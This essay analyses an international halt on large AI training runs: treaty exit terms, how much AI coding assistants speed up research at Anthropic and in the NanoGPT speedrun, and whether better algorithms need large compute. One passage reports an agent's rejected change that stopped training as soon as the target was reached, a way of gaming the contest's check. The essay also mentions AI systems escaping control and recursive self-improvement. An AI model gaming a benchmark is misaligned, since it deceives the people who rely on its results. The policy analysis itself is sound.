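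*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to study how long two rival countries would have reason to keep to a pause. In the model, available compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, and the other country has less time to respond. In Gan's numerical example, cooperation is sustainable for 18.9 months. If both countries do matching safety research and can verify it, this rises to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These figures depend on the assumptions of an invented example and are not forecasts. But the model gives a reason why a halt that works in its first year may become unstable later, and MIRI wants one that can last for decades.

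### When the halt would end

MIRI's draft has no end date. A state could withdraw after 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first. Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions for lifting the restrictions open, but suggest doing so once alignment researchers have succeeded for years and agree that their methods work, and once governments can control misuse and jointly monitor a cautious global AI project.

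Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines this problem more closely, assuming a compute limit that governments raise in steps. None of the past agreements in Finke's survey, which include treaties on nuclear weapons, warships and the climate, specified the conditions under which signatories could declare its goal achieved. Finke suggests that a good condition for relaxing the limit should track the real danger, be easy to verify, leave states some freedom and resemble something that has worked before. Finke gives most weight to tracking the danger.

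These aims conflict. Everyone can check whether a fixed end date has passed, but the date doesn't show whether AI has become safe to develop, and companies that expect the halt to end will use the time to prepare for a race. Governments could instead wait for a period without serious AI accidents, but accidents with today's models reveal little about stronger ones, and somebody who wanted the halt to continue could cause one deliberately.

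Progress in safety would be the most accurate condition for relaxing a treaty's limits, but it is difficult to measure. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early.

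Finke therefore recommends choosing the conditions later. The limit would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for raising it. These would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe disruption of society and AI systems that escape control. If the signatories could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. A government that wanted the halt to end would be in a strong position, because it could refuse both the conditions and the extension.

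A signatory could also withdraw early with four months' notice, roughly the time it took to complete the fastest frontier data centre so far. Finke chose this period so that members could respond if an outside country began to catch up. MIRI's longer notice period is instead meant to ensure that a departing state can't build dangerous AI.

Finke doesn't consider how to lift a ban on research, which would be harder to do in steps than raising a compute limit. Governments can raise a compute limit, watch what happens and lower it again, but they can't take back a training method that researchers have published. Under MIRI's rules, officials could first move a topic from prohibited to controlled, so that a few supervised groups could study it before anyone published the results. A successful ban would also reduce the danger of a compute overhang, because fewer new methods would be available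 for the first large run after the halt.

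## How much coding assistants speed up AI research

A halt on large training runs would leave today's coding assistants in use, so it could prevent only the additional speedup from better ones. Suppose today's assistants make researchers twice as fast as they would be without any, and the next generation would make them four times as fast. In three years, researchers would do six years' worth of unassisted work with today's assistants and twelve with the better ones, so the halt would hold back six years of progress. If the speedups were instead 1.2 and 1.4 times, it would hold back only about seven months, which is little for such a costly policy.

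If coding assistants speed up AI research a lot, today's assistants would also help people who want to get around the halt, by speeding up their search for cheaper training methods.

### From faster coding to faster research

Amdahl's law gives a first estimate of the speedup. If coding takes 40% of the time on a research project and an assistant makes coding ten times faster, the project takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the original time, which makes it about 1.6 times faster.

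The other 60% includes choosing experiments, waiting for them to finish and checking code. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, interviewed two of the most prolific contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. They said most of their time went into ideas that failed. One estimated spending about 20 hours tinkering before one record-breaking idea showed any promise. Once an idea worked, implementing it was usually quick. Some of the tinkering was coding too, but an assistant that only typed faster would have saved them less time than one might expect.

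Anthropic has the same problem at a larger scale. Its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, and its staff come up with more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

Assistants can also help with the rest of the work. In the example above, making everything other than coding just 1.3 times as fast would be enough to double the speed of the whole project.

Amdahl's law also assumes that people keep doing the same projects in the same way. When code takes much less effort to write, researchers can choose projects that need a lot of it, such as building a tool that tests a hundred variants of an idea. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase means coding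 agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher gets done.

A simple formula of the kind economists use shows how a large increase in code could produce a smaller increase in research. Suppose research output equals code^0.4 × other work^0.6. Eight times as much code, with other work unchanged, then gives 8^0.4 ≈ 2.3 times as much research. This is more than Amdahl's law would allow, because the formula assumes code can partly replace other work. But the eightfold figure counts lines of code and ignores their quality, so Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If useful code only tripled, research output would grow by a factor of 3^0.4 ≈ 1.6.

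### What the companies measure

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. This figure is the share of merged lines that the company can trace to Claude. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. Neither number is much evidence of speed, because an engineer who had Claude write all the code and then spent the whole day checking it would raise the share without finishing any sooner.

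Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, as they would have without AI. By the autumn, staff who used the company's most capable unreleased model put the figure at around twelve times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

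If the whole company did twelve times as much research, it would finish a year's work in a month, and no measurement of its models shows anything like that. People may be counting tasks they would never have bothered with before. METR has also found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them, which is one reason Anthropic expects the true figure for March to be lower than four.

Whenever Anthropic releases a Claude model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading these numbers as real training speed-ups, because the starting code leaves so much room for improvement.

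A second test measured judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

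Claude has also done a research project with little help. Anthropic gave a group of agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

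In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* defines AL3 as AI doing large parts of a task under close human direction. It defines AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", as AI completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

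Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. The rise over six months is striking even if the ratings are rough. But the index measures who does the work, and a task that Claude leads could take as long as before if most of that time is spent waiting for an experiment to finish.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is based on OpenAI's own measurements, and people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

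Anthropic has also published estimates of the overall effect. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, it said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it estimated that the speed-up was at least a factor of 1.5.

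### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most thorough outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time employees, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

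METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is a capability index that Anthropic adapted from one by Epoch AI, which combines scores on many tests into a single number. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

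Better scores could have causes other than AI assistance. In May 2026, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have caught up with its rivals or used an unusually large amount of compute for Mythos. METR later saw Anthropic's records and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, though other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

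These figures allow a rough estimate of AI's contribution. If the pace of progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. If the pace rose only to 1.4 times, the same share means AI raised it to about 1.3 times. So the best public data fit both a modest gain and a large one, and METR prefers the large one partly because of evidence it could not publish. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

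Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In his statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would help competitors and give others a roadmap for going faster. This worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave everyone else relying on METR's judgement. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, which counts in METR's favour. He adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

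METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic's August report that the models the company had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### What agents can do alone with little compute

METR's investigation covered one of the richest AI companies. Its July 2026 study of the NanoGPT speedrun is better evidence of what assistants could do for someone with a few chips.

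Contestants in the speedrun train a language model on eight H100s until it predicts new text to a fixed standard. They may change almost anything about the method. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. The two contributors METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, and said it was common to run most experiments on a single H100. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," one of them said. People could do this kind of research under every proposed compute limit, and some of it is useful well beyond the contest. Many developers now use the Muon optimizer, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training that began in the speedrun.

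Based on the interviews and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each change, METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work to cut the training time by 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave six AI models the same task. Each started from the March 2026 record, a run of about 86 seconds, and could use 32 H100s and spend up to $10,000 over five days.

The apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 saved about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At METR's price for human labour, $10,000 would have bought an improvement of around 4%. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas, but thought they were mostly "fiddling with knobs" and would be less useful for other models. One of the rejected changes stopped training as soon as the model first reached the target.

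METR sums up each agent's performance as an expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which the agent and human workers achieve the same improvement. With a smaller budget, the agent is the better buy. The result depends heavily on how expensive human progress is:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
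| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even a horizon of a few thousand dollars is small compared with the roughly $250,000 worth of labour people had put into the contest. METR concluded that agents working alone had so far had minimal effect on progress in it.

Mythos Preview could make one training program 52 times faster, while Opus 4.8 could barely improve another. The models are different, but the starting code matters more. Anthropic's test begins with code that nobody has optimised, while METR began with code that dozens of people had been improving for almost two years. According to METR, agents quickly find the easy improvements and then gain very little from a bigger budget, while people can still find harder ones. A group that starts a new project with poorly tuned code could therefore gain a lot from an agent, and a group at the frontier much less.

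The study has limits that could make agents look worse than they are. METR's setup ran many wasteful experiments, which made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks that fixing this would make the runs cheaper without making the best result much better. The starting record also included some improvements by earlier AI agents, so some of the easy improvements had already been made.

METR tested agents without human help, which The Decoder calls perhaps the study's biggest limitation, because people and AI usually work together. METR heard at Anthropic that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people and much less from agents working alone, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Models have also improved since the study. Claude Opus 5, which came out days later, scored 30.2% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games where Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5%. We can only guess whether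 that skill helps with training methods until somebody repeats the experiment.

### Another programming tool, or a loop

In 2023, Byrnes compared coding assistants to PyTorch, and the comparison still partly holds. A good software library gives every researcher a one-time speedup, perhaps a large one, and research then continues at the new speed. Most of what METR heard about at Anthropic fits this description, because people still chose the direction of the research and used AI to pursue it faster.

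Research on models built with PyTorch doesn't improve PyTorch very much, but AI research does improve coding assistants. Better assistants make researchers faster, but each improvement uses up an idea, and the next one may be harder to find. Whether this leads to runaway progress depends on which effect is stronger.

METR's study uses a standard economic model of research that makes this precise. If A is the efficiency of the best algorithms and R is the amount of research effort, then

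growth rate of A = R × A^(−β)

The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is 0, the same effort always yields the same percentage improvement. When β is 1, researchers must double their effort each time efficiency doubles to maintain the same growth rate.

If assistants are an ordinary tool, they multiply R by a fixed factor. In a feedback loop, R instead grows as the algorithms improve, in proportion to A^λ, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller.

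For example, suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes further progress 1.4 times harder, and the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling also leads to assistants that make research 1.2 times faster, the next doubling takes 12 × 1.4 ÷ 1.2 = 14 months and the one after that takes over 16, so progress slows despite the better assistants. If the assistants instead make research twice as fast with each doubling, the next three doublings take 8.4, 5.9 and 4.1 months. If this pattern continued, there would be infinitely many doublings within 40 months, but something else would limit progress first, probably the time and chips needed for experiments.

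In the speedrun, each 1% improvement took about the same human effort as the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. This suggests a β near 0, which favours the loop. But METR doubts that this pattern would hold over a wider range, and its estimates of effort are shaky. Early in the contest, a 1% improvement cost about $200, though those contestants were mostly borrowing ideas others had already worked out.

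Nobody has a good measurement of λ. The doubling at Anthropic doesn't provide one, because the company's assistants improved through larger training runs and more data as well as better algorithms. If governments stopped the large runs, assistants could improve only through methods and post-training, and each round of research would do less for the next. The loop may therefore not be self-sustaining under a compute cap, even if it is while companies can build ever larger models.

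METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute, experiments or data that would stop further acceleration in the next twelve months. This is important evidence for the loop, but METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. People who expect a loop also extend the trend in Anthropic's index. Benjamin Todd, in a post that thezvi quotes, projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps be close to full automation by the end of that year. A rise from 1% to 26% over six months fits that projection, but it also fits a curve that flattens at 60% because the remaining work needs judgement that Claude lacks.

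The expenditure horizon, the budget at which people overtake an agent, suggests a better test. Agents that kept up with people at any budget would have no horizon. METR says that if this were true across frontier AI research, many definitions would count that research as automated. In July 2026, the best agents on the speedrun fell behind people after about $3,000 of spending.

### Who gains more

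An assistant helps most where engineering takes up most of the time. If coding takes 60% of the work at a small company with three programmers, an assistant that makes coding ten times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of 2.2. If coding takes 25% at a large developer, where researchers mostly wait for long experiments, the same assistant gives a factor of 1.3. These percentages are invented to illustrate why a group short of engineers might benefit more from the same tool.

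Large developers, though, can use models they haven't released. Anthropic's staff reported their biggest gains with one, and METR counted three such models that finished training between July and October 2026. Large developers also use AI on a scale that no small group can match. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A small company could afford one run like METR's at $10,000, but a thousand would cost $10 million, mostly for the chips that run the experiments.

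A halt would weaken the first of these advantages. A company that couldn't train better models wouldn't keep its lead for long, because smaller actors would catch up as open-weight models improved. Smaller actors would still have fewer chips for experiments, but that matters only if developing better algorithms takes many chips.

There is little evidence from outside the large AI companies. In early 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates of how much AI helped them ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR calls surveys flawed evidence because people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities accurately. It also cites a 2025 experiment as evidence that people can do worse with AI than without it, although the tools have improved a great deal since then.

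Good ideas are also scarce among small groups. Of the 38 people who contributed to the NanoGPT speedrun, ten produced 90% of the total improvement. A coding assistant lets each of those ten try more ideas in a week. It is less clear that it helps the other 28 come up with ideas as good as theirs. Opponents of a halt need something like that to happen if they expect thousands of small groups to replace a few large laboratories.

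McCandlish's reason for the redactions gives them some support. If describing how Anthropic works would help others go faster, then part of the company's speed-up comes from know-how that others could copy, and smaller actors have not yet got all they could from the assistants they already have.

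## Whether better algorithms can be found without large amounts of compute

If a few chips are enough to find better algorithms, smaller actors could continue their research much as before during a halt. If the search takes thousands of chips, they would fall behind, and governments could slow everyone's research by restricting chips as well as training runs.

### What past improvements cost to develop

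*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Barnett chose these models because they were among the best open models at release and their developers had described the training in detail. The improvements range from the Transformer to ways of splitting one training run over thousands of chips.

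For each improvement, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper. He also recorded the combined speed of the researchers' chips where he could. Training the models in the Transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, all on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could repeat all those experiments in about 28 hours.

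Barnett found that about half of the improvements would have been possible under very strict limits, such as the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model (roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP), or a cluster of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would have to combine them with other measures, such as laws on research. He also doubts that US export controls on chips do much to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

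Readers can use the full list in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* to count how many improvements fit under other compute limits.

| Limit on the total for a paper's experiments | Improvements within it (of 36) | Those from 2024 (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible compute | 9 | 0 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 14 | 0 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 18 | 0 |
| 10²² FLOP | 24 | 1 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 29 | 3 |
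| 10²⁴ FLOP | 36 | 8 |

None of the 36 papers used as much compute as MIRI's ban would allow for a single run. MIRI's approval rule, which starts at 10²² FLOP, might have affected up to twelve of them.

Recent algorithmic improvements took far more compute to develop than older ones. Barnett excluded nine improvements that needed almost no compute and found that the compute used to develop an improvement grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 3.4. The computing speed a dollar buys grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers must also have been spending more. If the trend continues, a typical improvement in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and compute caps at that level might slow progress.

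But the trend shows how much compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Five of the eight improvements from 2024 came from DeepSeek. A company about to build a large model has good reason to test its ideas on large models, and it already has the chips.

Thirteen of the 36 improvements perform mathematically the same calculation more efficiently, for example by using less memory or dividing the work better among chips. They save time and money but do little to bring a forbidden run below a cap in FLOP. Of the 23 that change the calculation itself, only about nine would have fit under a limit at GPT-2's compute, so for these 23 the limit looks somewhat stricter than Barnett's headline figure suggests. However, the nine include the Transformer and several other basic parts of current models.

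The result for eight H100s should also be interpreted with care. Barnett has chip speeds for 23 of the 36 improvements, and ten of those were developed on hardware faster than eight H100s. Eight of the ten are methods for training on many chips at once, which a group with eight chips hardly needs. But most of the improvements with no recorded chip speed took more than 10²² FLOP. Eight H100s running at 40% of peak speed take a year to perform 10²³ FLOP, so a group that small would have been very slow to develop the improvements that required the most compute.

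Some of the study's limitations make a cap look less effective than it would be. Barnett could count only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts. He also left out earlier work that a paper built on, and later work confirming that a method still helped in larger models. If including all this raised the compute needed for each improvement tenfold, a limit of 10²² FLOP would have allowed 18 improvements instead of 24.

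Other limitations make a cap look more effective than it would be. If the researchers had been working under a cap, they would have run smaller experiments, stopped unpromising ones sooner and kept their chips running for longer. They might also have chosen different problems, such as how to get better performance from small models.

Barnett also left out post-training and had no access to the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Both omissions could matter for coding assistants. When he wrote, post-training generally took much less compute than pretraining, so improvements to it may have taken less compute to find. That may change as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning.

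### Gains that grow with scale

Barnett counts every improvement equally, although some matter far more than others. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which ones produced the gains. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

The researchers trained small models with and without certain improvements, and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested changes made training 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the type of network that many researchers used for language before the Transformer. Adding published estimates for other improvements, such as better training data, raised the total to about 76 times. That left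 a factor of almost 300 to explain.

Their explanation is that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the run. They trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and compared how quickly errors fell as compute increased. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach one level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

They then extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes a factor of 352, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text contributes 3.7, and the remaining improvements contribute 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360, which is most of the way to 22,000 on a logarithmic scale. The first two changes, whose benefits depend on the amount of compute,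 account for 88% of the total, also measured logarithmically.

If this is right, people with little compute have gained much less from better algorithms than people with a lot. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the period. Ten years of chip improvement at the usual rate would give a 32-fold gain.

Some measured algorithmic progress might be a by-product of growing compute. If developers invented nothing for five years but trained a larger Transformer each year, each new model would look more efficient than the last when compared with an LSTM of the same ability, because the Transformer's lead grows with size. The developers would show no algorithmic progress if the baseline were the Transformer they already had. A halt that stopped models from growing would also stop gains of this kind. Gundlach and colleagues therefore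 think that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

The weakest part of the argument is the extrapolation from small models. The researchers' largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and they extended its trend to runs many thousands of times larger. The LSTM might have done better with better settings, and they found little earlier work on how to scale one up. The two scale-dependent changes still explained most of the gain when the researchers made the difference between the trends 25% larger or smaller. But they ran no experiments on training data, and their study covers progress only up to 2023, before the rise of models that reason at length before answering.

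Even if the extrapolation is right, it is much stronger evidence against progress by some smaller actors than by others. The factor of 352 applies to a run about 77 times smaller than the threshold in MIRI's ban and 77,000 times smaller than the caps of 10²⁷ FLOP. A university group with a few dozen H100s could benefit from it during a halt, but somebody experimenting on a home computer would benefit much less.

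### Finding an idea and proving that it works

Critics of the argument from scale point out that researchers first found several of the largest advances in very small experiments. They cite the Transformer; mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token; and multi-query attention, which saves memory when a model runs. They estimate that the first experiments on each used around 10¹⁹ FLOP, about ten million times less than a current frontier run.

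A method that helps large models most can still show promise in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, detected the Transformer's growing advantage using models that a single modern chip can train. A careful researcher could detect a new design's advantage in the same way.

Small experiments can also mislead. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text, but it gave too little to the text. The rule works about as well as the correct one at small sizes, so the difference shows only in larger runs. DeepMind published a better rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, in 2022. By Barnett's count, the experiments behind it took about 10²³ FLOP, some 2,600 times as much as the Transformer paper. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later studies traced the 2020 error partly to small models and partly to mistakes such as leaving out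 some of the parameters, so more compute wasn't the only possible remedy.

Finding an idea often takes little compute, but proving that it works at scale can take a lot. A researcher with eight chips might have fifty ideas that help a small model and no way to tell which five would help a large one. A big developer can test all fifty at scale. Some methods may also make small models worse but large ones better. A researcher who can run only small experiments would discard these methods, and nobody knows how many there are.

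The critics' three examples may be unusually favourable to their case, because very large advances are probably the easiest to notice. Refining an idea can take much more compute than finding it. DeepSeek's version of mixture-of-experts took about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP to develop, roughly 3,000 times the total for the Transformer paper. The critics accept that the unpublished methods of today's companies may be harder to predict from small tests, and that taking away compute would slow research. One of them guesses that a fivefold cut in compute would roughly halve the speed of algorithmic progress if people do the research. If AI systems did all of it, progress might be 3.5 times slower, because the cut would also leave fewer chips to run them.

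How much evidence a developer needs that a method works depends on the size of the run it plans. A company about to spend a billion dollars on a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs evidence that its methods work at that size. A group limited to 10²³ FLOP needs them to work only at 10²³, and can test them at 10²¹. Sixteen H100s could run about 200 such tests in a year. A cap on run size therefore reduces the compute needed to test methods for the runs it permits. It would still prevent anyone from finding out which methods work only in larger models.

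### Whether labour can replace experiments

Coding assistants might let researchers manage with fewer chips. AI research needs labour, meaning people or AI systems to think and write code, and compute for experiments. With more labour, a group can design its experiments better, choose among them more carefully and stop the bad ones early. But it still needs some compute to train models and test its ideas.

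A common economic formula expresses how well one input can replace another:

Y = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of research, K the experiment compute and L the labour, all set to 1 today. The equal weights are an assumption. The number ρ measures how easily labour and compute replace each other. If ρ is positive, plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, but if it is negative, the scarcer input puts a ceiling on the pace of research, however much of the other is added. At 0, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, which has no ceiling but gives diminishing returns when only one input increases.

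| ρ | Ceiling with unlimited labour and today's compute | Pace with a tenth of the compute and today's labour | Pace with a tenth of the compute and ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | none | 0.46 | 3.5 |
| 0 | none | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Labour cannot replace compute at all | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The last column matters most for smaller actors, who would have few chips during a halt but could get a lot of help from AI systems. Ten times the labour fully makes up for having a tenth of the compute if ρ is 0 or more, but the extra labour is almost useless if ρ is −1.

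Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to try to estimate how easily compute can replace researchers' labour. Compute became much cheaper over the period relative to researchers' salaries. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests compute can replace labour. They found compute and labour highly interchangeable, equivalent to a ρ of about 0.6.

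A second version of the analysis accounts for the possibility that researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models. It replaces experiment compute with the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its experiment compute divided by its training compute. Each of these experiments required more compute as models grew. In this version the result reversed, and labour seemed unable to replace these experiments at all.

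Whitfill and Wu don't know which version is right, and they have only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Companies rarely reveal their experiment compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's estimate for the same year suggests that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final runs. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the error wouldn't distort the results, but if the true ratio changed over time, both results could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong.

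Under the second version, a halt that only caps the size of single runs might not leave researchers short of large experiments, even if labour can't replace them. Suppose a cap cut the largest permitted run to a thousandth of its present size but left companies their chips. They could then run a thousand times as many experiments near the new maximum. To make those experiments scarce, governments would also have to limit the chips.

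Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks labour can replace a good deal of compute. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that once AI systems could do all AI research, software might improve faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. They named two major obstacles, the limited number of experiments and the months it takes to train each new model. Epoch AI developed the objection about experiments using an estimate from American manufacturing, where ρ, a measure of how easily labour and capital can replace each other, is about −0.4. With that value, research could never go more than about six times as fast as today, however many brilliant AI researchers a company had.

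Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such a low ceiling is implausible. Factories have no equivalent of testing an idea on a small model first, and the manufacturing figures measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best person. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold in under a year, despite the shortage of experiments.

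He also disputes the idea that only large experiments count. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can afford fewer experiments near that size than it once could. If these were essential, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This history doesn't settle the matter, because each leading company may have kept running plenty of large experiments. A company that raised its spending on a model from $1 million to $100 million could also have spent another $100 million on a thousand tests, each a thousandth of that size.

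Newer economic work hasn't settled the question either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats labour, experiment compute, inference compute, training compute and data as separate inputs that could run short. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on when AI can replace human labour and leaves shortages of experiment compute to future research.

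These arguments all concern a company that keeps a large stock of chips while its supply of AI labour grows. A smaller actor has few chips, and must also run its AI researchers on them or pay someone else to use a model. Davidson could be right about large companies even if small groups still struggle to find better algorithms.

### If compute stopped growing

Forecasters have also tried to estimate how much AI progress would slow if compute stopped growing. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, study the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. In their model, investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute means slower growth in abilities. But they assume that software can't improve explosively on its own, and whether it can is one of the main points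 in dispute.

A more detailed estimate comes from the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project built to forecast AI progress. In early 2026, a member of the model's team used it in an online discussion of Senator Sanders's plan to ban new data centres. The estimate uses the assumptions of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters. The main milestone is an automated coder, an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

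| When compute stops growing | Automated coder arrives | Further time to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | more than 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

Halting large training runs at the start of 2027 delays the automated coder by nine years, but halting them at the start of 2029 delays it by only about one.

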